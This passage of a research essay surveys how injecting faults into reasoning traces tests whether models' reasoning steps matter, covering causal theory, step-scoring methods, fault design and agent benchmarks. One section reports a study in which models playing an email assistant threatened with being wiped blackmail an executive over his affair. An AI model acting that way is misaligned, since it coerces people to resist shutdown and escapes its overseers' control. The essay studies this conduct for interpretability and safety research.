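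The pen trace contains a similar pair in steps 3 and 4. Suppose the experimenter removes step 5, edits one of these steps in place to change 76 to 78, and asks for the answer. The model can still read 76 in the other step. Neither fault alone changes the answer from 76, so both steps appear to carry no weight, but changing them together may well produce 78.

The difference between the single faults and the paired fault shows how the steps combine. Let E₃ and E₄ be the fall in the probability of 76 from each single fault, and E₃₄ the fall when both are present. The interaction is

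I = E₃₄ − E₃ − E₄.

If either step is enough, as with the first pair of matches, the ideal values are E₃ = E₄ = 0 and E₃₄ = 1, so I = 1. If the answer needs both steps, a fault in either one changes it, so all three effects equal 1 and I = −1. If the joint effect is the sum of the two single effects, I = 0. Real effects will fall between these values, but a clearly positive interaction is a sign that each step could support the answer when the other was faulty.

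Testing pairs of steps can take far more rollouts than testing single steps. A trace with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling its length roughly quadruples that number. The five-step pen trace has 10 pairs, a 30-step trace has 435 and a 100-step trace has 4,950. At 100 rollouts per test, the 100-step trace needs 10,000 rollouts for single faults and 495,000 for pairs. With three kinds of fault, each pair would need nine tests. Paired tests would still miss cases where three steps each support the answer on their own, and a 100-step trace has 161,700 groups of three.

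Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to give partial credit in such cases. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each winning voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. By this measure, steps 3 and 4 of the pen trace would each get 1/2, whereas single-fault tests give them 0. Finding *k* still requires searching through groups of steps.

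Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, search for a small set of steps that preserves the answer. Trying every subset of a 30-step trace would take about a billion tests, so they remove the least harmful step, retest each remaining step, and repeat until no step can be removed without changing the answer. This takes at most 900 tests. On six sets of questions and four models, including GPT-5, the procedure removed an average of 46% of the steps and kept the original answer in 86% of cases. In principle it should have kept the answer in every case, because it is meant to accept only deletions that preserve the answer, so some of the checks along the way were evidently unreliable.

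Their comparison with a method that needs less computation shows the effect of redundancy directly. That method scores every step once, by deleting it alone, and then removes the lowest-scoring steps together. When both methods removed half of each trace, the single-round method kept the answer 70% of the time and the step-by-step method kept it 79% of the time. Removing steps at random kept it 47% of the time. The single-round method would rate steps 3 and 4 of the pen trace as equally dispensable and might delete both. Retesting after deleting step 4 would show that the model now needs step 3.

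A rougher sign of redundancy is a trace that helps as a whole although no single step seems to. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls a trace "scaffolding" if reasoning raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points but step necessity is 20% or less. It calls the trace "decorative" if both figures are low and "genuine" if both are high. The scheme has no name for traces that barely improve accuracy but whose steps still affect the answer, which Lanham and colleagues found on LogiQA.

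### Backups that never had to act

In overdetermination, both causes operate. Philosophers call it preemption when only one of two possible causes operates and the other is a backup. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats these as the basic ways an outcome can have more than one sufficient cause.

Halpern and Pearl illustrate preemption with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's equally accurate throw would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so under the but-for test she didn't cause it to break, which seems plainly wrong.

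Step 2 of the pen trace may be a cause of this kind. In the original run, the model took 96 from step 2 and subtracted 20. If step 2 had contained 98 instead, the model might have caught the mistake in its check and restored 76. Regenerating the continuation would then show no effect, even though the model originally computed 76 from the 96 in step 2.

Halpern's 2015 definition handles such cases by freezing the backup in its actual state. An event is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it while some set of other facts stayed as they actually were. The definition also excludes causes with superfluous parts. In the bottle example, we freeze the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it whichever actual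 facts were frozen.

The definition carries over to the pen trace with four variables. *M* is the number in step 2, *S* is the result in step 3, *C* records whether the check finds a mistake, and *A* is the answer. Assume a simple rule for each:

- *S* = *M* − 20;
- *C* is "yes" if *M* differs from 96, and otherwise "no";
- *A* = *S* if *C* is "no", and 76 if *C* is "yes".

In the original run, step 2 gives *M* = 96, step 3 gives *S* = 76, the check for a mistake gives *C* = "no", and the answer is *A* = 76. Changing *M* to 98 makes *S* = 78 but also turns *C* to "yes", so *A* remains 76. If *C* is held at "no", *A* becomes 78, so the 96 in step 2 was a cause of the answer. An experimenter could test this by changing 96 to 98, letting the model rewrite step 3, inserting a check that reports no mistake, and asking for the answer. An ordinary in-place edit also keeps the check fixed, but it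 keeps step 3 fixed too, and 96 affects the answer through step 3.

Chockler and Halpern worry that their treatment of the rock example relies on an unrealistic case, since a world in which Billy throws accurately and still misses contradicts the story. Inserting a check that overlooks an obvious error raises the same worry, but with less force, because the models in Saffarini's tests rarely noticed inserted errors. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) addresses the more basic question of why anyone should care what would happen without a backup that really exists. It argues that we are seldom sure of every detail of a causal model, and a simpler model without the backup may fit our observations equally well.

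Philosophers haven't settled on one definition of a cause. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, and either match would have been enough to start the fire. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition, each match is a cause of the fire. Under Halpern's revision, the two matches together are the cause and each is only part of it. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the two main theories in this tradition both violate a principle that follows from the ordinary meanings of preemption and overdetermination. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

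Halpern and Pearl insist that to show Suzy's rock broke the bottle, one needs some fact that would have been different if Billy's had done it, such as which rock hit. In the pen example, the final answer can't serve as that fact, because it is 76 whether the model used step 2 or recalculated from the question. The later steps might, if the experimenter records them, since a model that writes "96 − 20" is doing something different from one that starts again with 12 × 8.

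### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) devised a score that gives steps credit for acting as backups without testing every pair of steps. "Aha moments" are points where a model writes something like "Wait, let me check" and goes over its work again. In a post about the research on the forum LessWrong, the researchers distinguish "and" steps, which determine the answer jointly with earlier steps, from "or" steps, which could produce the answer even if the earlier steps failed. A necessity test finds the "and" steps but can mislabel an "or" step as unused.

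Each step therefore goes through two tests. The necessity test compares the original step with an altered version while the earlier steps stay intact. The sufficiency test makes the same comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps. In both, the researchers cut the trace after the step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability the model gives to *y\**, the answer it gives after reading the full trace. With *C* for the earlier steps, *s* for the step, and a prime for an altered version:

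- necessity effect *N* = P(*y\** | *C*, *s*) − P(*y\** | *C*, *s*′)
- sufficiency effect *S* = P(*y\** | *C*′, *s*) − P(*y\** | *C*′, *s*′)
- True-Thinking Score = ½(|*N*| + |*S*|)

The score uses absolute values because a step that pushes the model away from its eventual answer has still influenced it.

Here is the calculation for the check in step 4 of the pen trace, with invented probabilities for the answer 76:

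| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is ½(0.04 + 0.60) = 0.32. A necessity test alone would have given 0.04 and made the check look almost useless, but the second row shows that the model relies on it heavily when the earlier numbers are wrong.

The sufficiency test resembles a paired fault, except that it pairs each step with all the earlier steps at once. The number of tests therefore grows linearly with the length of the trace, not quadratically, but the experimenter doesn't learn which earlier step the check was backing up. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also aims to measure both properties for reasoning steps. Zhao and colleagues object that its method always leaves the earlier steps unchanged, so it measures only what they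 call necessity.

The researchers alter a step by raising or lowering its numbers by 1, 2 or 3. If a step has no numbers, like the plan in step 1, they delete it instead. For commonsense questions, where numbers are rare, they replace the steps with subtly wrong versions written by GPT-5.

### How many steps scored close to zero

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. The two effects then add up to at most 0.01, so altering the step changes the answer's probability by at most one percentage point in either test.

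On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this standard. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but the largest did not have the fewest. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, which a reader might expect to matter.

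A few steps had very large effects, although the average score was only around 0.03 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, a harder competition. In that test, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. A score above 0.7 requires both effects to exceed 0.4, so the steps above 0.7 were both necessary and sufficient to a considerable degree. High and low scores alternated within the same trace, although later steps tended to score higher. Some self-checks were decorative too, with about 12% of them in the Qwen model and 21% in a small Nemotron model scoring below 0.005.

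To test whether the scores were useful, the researchers removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from what was left. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of it. This suggests that overdetermination doesn't explain most of the low scores. If most of the low-scoring steps had scored low only because other low-scoring steps could replace them, removing them all together should have reduced accuracy much more.

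They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 of its traces, each with the lowest-scoring half removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its average trace shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share that remained. On the easier GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and the traces became a fifth shorter.

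In the steering experiment, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average over steps that scored zero. Adding this difference to a step's activations should make the model use the step more, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

They added it where a model had answered correctly despite an altered step. If the model now used the step, the step's error should lead to a wrong answer. Across three models and three sets of problems, the answer became wrong in 14.0% to 59.5% of cases, compared with 1.5% to 21.5% for a random change of the same size. They also subtracted it where an altered step had misled the model, and the answer became correct in 35.3% to 91.2% of cases.

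The second set of numbers is weaker evidence than it appears, because random changes also corrected between 20.6% and 76.5% of those answers. For the Llama model on MATH, the deliberate change corrected 54.2% and the random one 47.9%. All the rates also come from whichever layer of the network worked best, which raises the numbers for every method. There is therefore stronger evidence that steering can make a model use a step than that it can make a model disregard one.

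### Does a low score show that a step is decorative?

A sufficiency effect close to zero can arise in two ways. Suppose the earlier steps of the pen trace contain errors, and the model gives 76 a probability of 0.97 whether or not the check is intact. The model has presumably worked out the answer from the question, which the experiment leaves unaltered. If the probability is instead 0.02 in both cases, the model has followed the earlier errors even when the intact check would have corrected them. Only the second case is good evidence that the model does not use the content of the check.

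In the first case, the question is a backup that neither test removes. The model might have used every step in the original run without needing them, just as the bottle would have broken without Suzy. Easy problems are especially likely to produce such results, as ARC Easy did for Lanham and colleagues, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise predicts fewer influential steps on easier datasets. A high share of decorative steps on MATH may therefore reflect how easily these models solve the problems as much as how they reason. Publishing the probabilities as well as their differences would let readers tell the two cases apart.

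Zhao and colleagues do have evidence of the second kind for self-checks. In the decorative self-checks they examined, altering the earlier steps always turned the model's correct answer into a wrong one, even though the checks could contain enough information to correct it. Steering the model towards such checks recovered the correct answer in up to about 51% of cases. This supports the word "decorative" much better than a low score does, because it shows that the model could use the information in the checks but didn't without steering.

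The small numerical changes also make results hard to interpret. A model that can multiply 12 by 8 can easily correct 98 back to 96, so an unchanged probability may only mean that the model corrected the error. In algebra, a small change can also make a line obviously wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the altered version of a check of a trigonometric identity contains the term −2 sin⁵ *x*, which resembles nothing in the original. The model's confidence changed by less than a hundred-billionth. That may mean that the model wasn't using the check, or that it disregarded the altered version.

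Early answers can measure only a step's immediate effect. The plan in step 1 leads the model to multiply and then subtract, but deleting it may hardly affect an answer the model gives immediately. *Thought Anchors* (2025) forced 100 early answers at each sentence and found that calculations caused the largest shifts, but it warns that earlier statements may already have determined those calculations. Pruning has the same limitation, because a model can read 76 off the remaining steps without the plan that led it to write them.

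The True-Thinking Score is also a poor test of whether checking works. In both of its tests, the model receives a check that is already written. In normal use, the model writes the check itself, and checking helps when the model finds an error while writing. The pen trace's check could score zero as text even if the model would have caught the 98 while writing it.

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as an approximate probe, not a definitive record of the model's reasoning. A score below 0.005 shows that slightly changing the step's numbers, or removing the step if it has none, barely affects an answer given immediately afterwards. To find out how a plan or a check affects the rest of the trace, the experimenter has to replace the step and let the model continue from there, as *Thought Anchors* does in its main method.

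## What kinds of fault give a fair test?

An experimenter can alter a reasoning step by inserting a wrong number, a false statement or an irrelevant sentence, and each tests something different. Some alterations couldn't change the answer even if the model followed them exactly.

The table applies the common types of fault to the five-step pen trace, in which a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, 20 of the pens are faulty, and the model answers 76.

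| Fault | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 12 × 8 = 98 | Does the answer depend on this value? |
| Swapped operator | 12 + 8 = 20 | Does it depend on which calculation the model does here? |
| Reversed logic | "20 pens are faulty, so add 20" | Does it depend on the direction of this inference? |
| False fact | "Each box holds 10 pens" | Does the model follow the trace when the question contradicts it? |
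| Deleted step | Step 2 is missing | Can the model manage without this text? |
| Irrelevant text | A sentence about the history of pens | Does any interruption change the answer? |
| Paraphrase (control) | "Twelve boxes of eight make 96" | Does rewording alone change the answer? |

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses the first two types for arithmetic and five kinds of verbal fault for other tasks. Two of the verbal faults are claims about the answer. One asserts a wrong answer with false certainty, and the other rules out the correct one. If a model changes its answer after one of these faults, it is responding to the claim, so the change reveals little about the original step's role.

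Deleting a step adds no wrong content, but the model may write the step again when it regenerates the text that follows. Inserting irrelevant text shows how much an interruption matters by itself. If a stray sentence about pens changes the answer as often as a wrong number does, the number probably wasn't the reason. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* found that paraphrasing all the reasoning up to some point removed expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy, so paraphrase is not a fully neutral control. For a one-step fault, rewording only the step under test is a closer match.

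Whether numerical or verbal faults propagate more often depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, numerical faults propagated 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic, compared with 18.6% for verbal faults. On object counting, numerical faults propagated less often than verbal ones, at 16.2% against 24.2%. A changed number is a strong fault when the task consists of arithmetic, but the model can often ignore it in other tasks. Pooling the results hides these opposite effects. In the paper's regression on 28,584 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of fault for 0.8%.

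The size of a numerical change had little effect on the propagation rate. Adding 1 to a number, doubling it, or doubling it and adding 3 gave rates within four percentage points of one another, on both easy and hard arithmetic. This mildly supports the True-Thinking Score's reliance on small changes.

### Faults that resemble real mistakes

Engineers want injected faults to represent the faults that occur in use, because a system may handle one type much better than another. A system's overall tolerance coverage is the sum of *p* × *c* over all fault types, where *p* is the share of real faults that are of a given type and *c* is the probability that the system handles a fault of that type.

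Suppose a model uses the wrong quantity in 90% of its mistakes and slips in arithmetic in the other 10%. It recovers from 40% of the wrong-quantity mistakes and 95% of the arithmetic slips, so its coverage is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.455, or about 46%. An experimenter who injected only arithmetic slips would report 95%. This is a real risk because altering a digit is the easiest fault to automate.

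Researchers can choose more realistic faults by starting with mistakes that models make. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) corrupts worked solutions to school-level problems with six types of fault, chosen after a diagnostic training run: calculation errors, random numbers, wrong operators, wrong operands, unnecessary steps and forgotten steps. A wrong operand is a valid number from the problem or the trace that the model uses in the wrong place. In the pen problem, a model could write 20 × 8 = 160, using the number of faulty pens instead of the number of boxes. Adding 1 or 2 to a result would rarely produce this mistake. Estimating coverage would also require the frequency of each type.

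The mixture of faults matters less when the goal is only to find out whether an answer depended on a particular step, because a single well-chosen fault can show that. But the model must still process the altered step roughly as it would process its own writing. Otherwise, its response will be weak evidence about the original run.

### Faults that cannot change the answer

Software developers use small injected faults to judge how good their tests are. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the share of mutants killed indicates how thorough the tests are.

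Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of 1 runs the same number of times whether its condition is "continue while *i* is less than 10" or "continue while *i* is not equal to 10". No test can kill an equivalent mutant, and no general procedure can identify every one. If a set of tests kills 80 of 100 mutants, and 10 of the other 20 are equivalent, the tests have killed 80 of the 90 mutants that could be killed, or 89%.

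Reasoning traces can have equivalent faults too. Step 4 of the pen trace checks the multiplication by adding the 80 pens in 10 boxes to the 16 pens in 2 boxes. An automatic editor might change this to 72 pens in 9 boxes and 24 pens in 3 boxes. That changes four numbers, but the total is still 96. A model that relied completely on this step would still answer 76, and the experiment would wrongly count the step as unused.

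Whether a fault is equivalent can also depend on the question. If the question were whether the shop has more than 50 good pens, changing 96 to 98 would raise the count from 76 to 78, but the answer would still be yes. Multiple-choice questions have a milder version of this problem, as the televisions example from Lanham and colleagues showed.

Equivalent faults, which introduce no real mistake, make reasoning steps look more decorative than they are. About a fifth of the sentences rewritten by Lanham and colleagues may have contained no real mistake. If those sentences never changed an answer, the score of 0.52 on AQuA would rise to 0.52 ÷ 0.8 = 0.65 when only real mistakes are counted.

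In arithmetic, an experimenter can screen for equivalent faults by carrying the altered value through the remaining steps and checking that the answer changes. A human reader usually has to check verbal faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), annotators check chatbot responses that have been corrupted by changes such as reversing cause and effect or swapping a name. They judge whether each response would now mislead a user, and can answer "borderline". The same procedure would work for the steps of a trace.

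An equivalent mutant of a program always gives the same output as the original, but a language model can get the answer wrong after a change that leaves the reasoning correct. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal changed units partway through solutions, for example by giving a jogger's total as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. The correct answer was still 4 hours, yet even mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy. Experimenters can therefore deliberately inject equivalent faults as a control. Since the content is still true, any change in the answer must be due to the disturbance.

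### Sentences the model could have written

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model reacts differently to text it could have produced itself. They call an inserted sentence on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it after the preceding reasoning, and off-policy if not.

The main tests used simulated decisions about blackmail and whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, the model plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It reads that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him.

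The researchers tried to discourage such behaviour by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered consequences, proposed an alternative, suggested a pause or questioned the plan. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, borrowed from another model's traces, or borrowed from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many possible next sentences from the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. They then compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it:

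| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
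| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

The model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones in both scenarios. The difference in final decisions was larger. Off-policy sentences mostly barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while resampled sentences had much greater effects and in some cases reduced the rates to zero.

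The local effects can't explain all of that difference. In the blackmail scenario, the plan changed after nearly the same share of resampled sentences (67.4%) as handwritten ones (64.7%). But these figures don't show the direction of the change. In one of the paper's examples, a handwritten question about whether the approach is right leads the model away from Kyle's passcode and towards exploiting his affair.

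The same words at the same point would have the same effect whether they were resampled or handwritten, so the advantage of resampling must come from which sentences it selects and where. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" exactly fits the guess before it, that someone else might have Kyle's passcode, while the handwritten sentences are more general. Resampling also works only at points where the model sometimes expresses the intended meaning, and the model may be easier to influence at those points. Using the model's own token probabilities to help choose sentences didn't close the gap with resampling, so choosing a probable sentence is apparently not enough.

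On mathematics problems, the local pattern reversed. Resampled sentences had no effect 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, although they scored slightly higher on a five-point scale of average effect (3.84 against 3.49). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics may depend less on context. Most experiments that corrupt reasoning use mathematics, so the blackmail results don't show that those experiments underestimate how much the steps matter. The inserted sentences were also doubts and questions, and a false calculation may not have the same effect.

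### When off-policy faults are useful

An off-policy fault gives the experimenter exact control. To learn what happens when 96 becomes 98, the experimenter can write 98 into the trace. A capable model might make that mistake on its own once in 10,000 attempts, so getting one natural example would take about 10,000 samples. The few traces that contain the natural mistake might also differ from the rest in other ways.

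*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* defends its unnatural faults by arguing that models increasingly receive wrong steps they didn't write. These steps may come from a tool, a retrieved document, another model working on part of the task, a person who edits the reasoning, or an attacker. Text the model would never have written is the representative fault for testing these cases.

As a compromise, *FACT-E* has a language model write the faulty continuation. The model receives the original opening steps and an instruction to make a particular kind of error. In one example, it correctly identifies the sides of a right triangle and then divides by the wrong one. This keeps the style consistent, but the continuation isn't fully on-policy, because the model might never have made the error without the instruction.

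### Do models notice the edit?

If a model detects that someone has tampered with its reasoning, it may ignore the altered step for that reason. The answer would then stay the same even if the model normally relies on such steps.

The open models that Napa and colleagues tested mainly noticed irrelevant insertions. When the researchers inserted a relevant sentence that didn't follow from the previous one, accuracy fell well below chance. The models also spotted changes in other models' traces about as well as in their own, so they seem to have no special ability to recognise their own reasoning.

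Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some closed models detected inserted text more often. They started with 1,527 low-stakes choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, let the model continue, and asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

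When the inserted text took the form of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 detected alterations with a balanced accuracy of 67.6% (the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text). It never flagged unaltered text, so it must have caught about 35% of the alterations. When the researchers asked in the most effective way they tried, it caught 95%. They couldn't edit the model's hidden reasoning, so they put an imitation of it in the visible reply, which may be easier to recognise as foreign.

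Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its original preference in 48.6% of these trials. In about half of those cases (25% of all trials), it didn't identify the text as foreign when asked. In another 11% of trials, it identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway. Asking a model whether it noticed an edit is therefore a poor way to find the trials in which the edit's foreignness affected the result.

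Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the inserted text, while a conflict with the models' preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their original answer. To separate the two effects, the researchers also inserted text that argued for the option the model already preferred. This resembles an equivalent fault because the style is unfamiliar but the conclusion is unchanged. An experiment on reasoning steps could include the same control.

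Small flaws in the test software can also reveal an edit. In trials that replayed longer records of models at work, the software added hidden formatting tags to some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the text.

### Checks from agent testing

Researchers who inject faults into the work of AI agents have had to decide which faults count as valid evidence. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, test programs that look for failures in agents' records, and they plant some of those failures themselves. (This Zhao is not the first author of the True-Thinking Score paper.) They admit a set of planted faults as evidence only if it passes five checks:

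1. Each fault corresponds to a documented way in which agents fail.
2. No simple rule based on how the faults were made can find them.
3. Runs with and without faults look alike overall.
4. The label that marks a step as faulty doesn't depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that the faults are real, in a record where nobody has to guess which steps depend on which.

Neither set of faults in *CatchBench* passed the checks. The first set altered records of which earlier event each step relied on. In every unaltered record, a step that used a file pointed to the most recent event involving that file, and every planted fault broke this pattern. A rule that looked only for the broken pattern found all 188 faults and flagged none of the 188 unaltered runs. The second set removed this way of detecting the faults, but the evidence on the first three checks was inconclusive, and no people had yet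 confirmed the faults. *CatchBench* therefore does not count results from either set as evidence.

The second check is the easiest for trace experiments to fail, because a detector or the model under test might recognise altered steps by their length, layout or vocabulary. Saffarini's fixed template carries this risk. *The Last Word Often Wins* reduces it by giving each corrupted step the same length and grammatical structure as the original.

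*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent could have known when it relied on a fault. In one test, an agent tries to change a flight booking, and the booking system reports success but leaves the booking as it was. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has been changed, it has adopted the fault, but it has ignored evidence only if it had already seen that the booking was unchanged.

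For an observation to count as evidence against a fault, He and colleagues require five things:

- Its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the fault.
- It concerns the same person, order or other item.
- It concerns the same request or state of affairs.
- The fault hasn't altered it.
- It is enough to contradict the fault, given what the agent already knows.

They also record whether evidence against the fault appeared before the agent first used the affected fact. In the booking test, agents adopted the fault in 101 of 141 runs. They saw contrary evidence in 44 of those 101 runs, but in 27 of the 44 it came after first use, too late to prevent the error. A claim that agents trusted the fault despite evidence against it would therefore rest on the remaining 17 runs, not on the 141 used for the headline adoption rate.

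Evidence also affected how often agents adopted the fault. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to look at the booking again, adoption rose from 76 of 115 matched runs to all 115. An experiment without the cue would have made the same agents look much more dependent on the false report.

In a reasoning trace, the evidence that an injected value is wrong is often available from the start. The pen question gives 12 boxes of 8, so a model can tell that 98 is wrong before using it in step 3. The timing of any correction also matters, because a model might write 98 − 20 = 78 in step 3 and correct itself in step 4. The fault would then have caused an error that doesn't appear in the final answer.

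### A checklist for reasoning traces

Adapted to traces, these requirements suggest the following checks:

1. State what the experiment is meant to find out, and choose a type of fault that can answer it.
2. To estimate tolerance coverage, take the types of fault and their frequencies from mistakes that models make, or from the outside corruption of interest.
3. Confirm that each altered step is wrong and that following it would lead to a different answer. Have people check a sample.
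4. Include edits that leave the content true, and subtract their effect.
5. Test whether a simple program can pick out the altered steps by length, layout or style.
6. Report whether the model could plausibly have written the fault, and how often it recognises the edit when asked.
7. Record what evidence against the fault the model had before it first used the altered content, and whether it corrected itself later.
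8. Decide which steps count as faulty before seeing how the model responds.

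## Where in the trace should faults be placed?

A wrong number can change the answer when placed in one sentence of a trace but have no effect in the next. Position also matters for hardware faults. Flipping the top bit of a number's exponent corrupted far more outputs than flipping the adjacent sign bit, and averaging over positions would have hidden the difference. Text adds a difficulty because a trace is one continuous string of tokens, so an experimenter has to decide where each step begins and ends before choosing an injection site.

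### Cutting a trace into steps

*TRACES* (2026) describes four ways to divide a trace into steps. An experimenter can treat every token or sentence as a step, cut at the blank lines that models write between thoughts, instruct the model to write a special marker between steps, or ask a model to divide the text. Blank lines seem to be the most common choice, but researchers haven't agreed on what a step is. A single mathematical step often takes several sentences, and models often place special markers between equations that belong to the same step.

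The main evidence for splitting a trace into steps at blank lines comes from PRM800K, a large collection of solutions that people labelled step by step. According to *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), those labels suggest that the breaks often come where a solution moves to a new subgoal. The paper acknowledges that researchers have done little to validate any way of splitting traces, and it checks its own results with other splitting methods.

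How a trace is divided into steps can change the share of steps that are decorative, even when the model behaves identically. Suppose a trace has 30 sentences and only one of them affects the answer. If each sentence is a step, 97% of the steps are decorative. If the experimenter groups the sentences into six blocks of five, one block affects the answer and 83% are decorative. Shares from studies that divide traces differently therefore aren't directly comparable.

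Larger steps can also reveal effects that smaller ones hide. Steps 3 and 4 of the pen trace can each make up for the loss of the other, so deleting only one may not change the answer. Deleting both as a single block shows the experimenter that the block mattered, but not which sentence in it did.

### Choosing the sites

Testing every site avoids the risk of missing the important one, but it can take a lot of compute. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reduce the compute by generating no new text. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one unit of the question or trace at a time. In a single pass, the model calculates how probable each later unit of the original trace would have been without the missing one. The user decides how large a unit is. If each sentence of the question and each step of the trace is a unit, a 3-sentence question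 and a 30-step trace need 34 passes, including one for the original. Regenerating the trace 100 times per step would take 3,000 continuations.

AttriCoT fits a linear model to these measurements. When each test removes only one unit and the fit includes no penalty term, the result is a simple subtraction:

importance of unit *i* for unit *t* = *L*(*t* with everything present) − *L*(*t* with *i* removed)

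Here *L* is the average log probability of the tokens in unit *t*. The scores form a grid showing how much each unit supports every later one, including the answer. On GSM8K, the scores matched the models' behaviour better than the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors*, by up to 15–30% depending on the model.

Like other single-fault tests, removing one unit at a time underrates steps that can substitute for each other. Wei and colleagues also try removing random pairs, which takes twice the computation. But their linear model has no interaction term, so it can only divide a joint effect between the two steps. The method also leaves the later text unchanged, so it has the same limits as an in-place edit.

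Random sampling takes less compute, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it when they corrupted three steps per trace. It gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect of a step, which is usually what an engineer estimating coverage wants. It is poor at finding rare important steps. If one step in 30 matters, three random choices miss it 90% of the time. The sampling unit also matters, because choosing a random token and corrupting the sentence around it selects long sentences more often than short ones.

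An experimenter can instead place faults at fixed positions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* placed them 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each trace and found that they propagated to a wrong answer in 33.5%, 27.4% and 22.5% of continuations respectively. Early faults seem to do more harm, but they also leave more steps after them, and propagation rose with the number of steps left, from 19.7% with one or two remaining to 41.0% with nine or more.

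Holding the number of remaining steps constant creates another problem, because traces with later faults are then longer and their questions are probably harder. A trace with three or four steps left after a fault at the 25% mark has about four or five steps in total, while one with three or four left after the 75% mark has 12 to 16. Among traces with three or four steps remaining, faults in the middle propagated less often than early or late ones. The paper attributes this reversal to late faults in traces from BIG-Bench Hard, its most difficult collection.

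Steps can also be grouped by what they do, such as planning or calculating. Function and position overlap, because a plan usually comes before the calculations it calls for. *Thought Anchors* usefully plots the importance of each type of sentence against its average position. A sample stratified by function still depends on accurate labels, since a mislabelled step goes into the wrong group.

The fourth option is to choose sites using a signal that takes little compute to obtain. One candidate is attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Wei and colleagues explored setting the attention to a unit to zero in one layer, which takes one full pass and many partial passes that each need much less compute. Using any such signal reduces the number of tests, but it can make a trace look more dependent on its steps than it is, because the experimenter tests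 only the sites that already looked important. The experimenter also can't discover important steps that the signal missed without testing some of the unselected sites.

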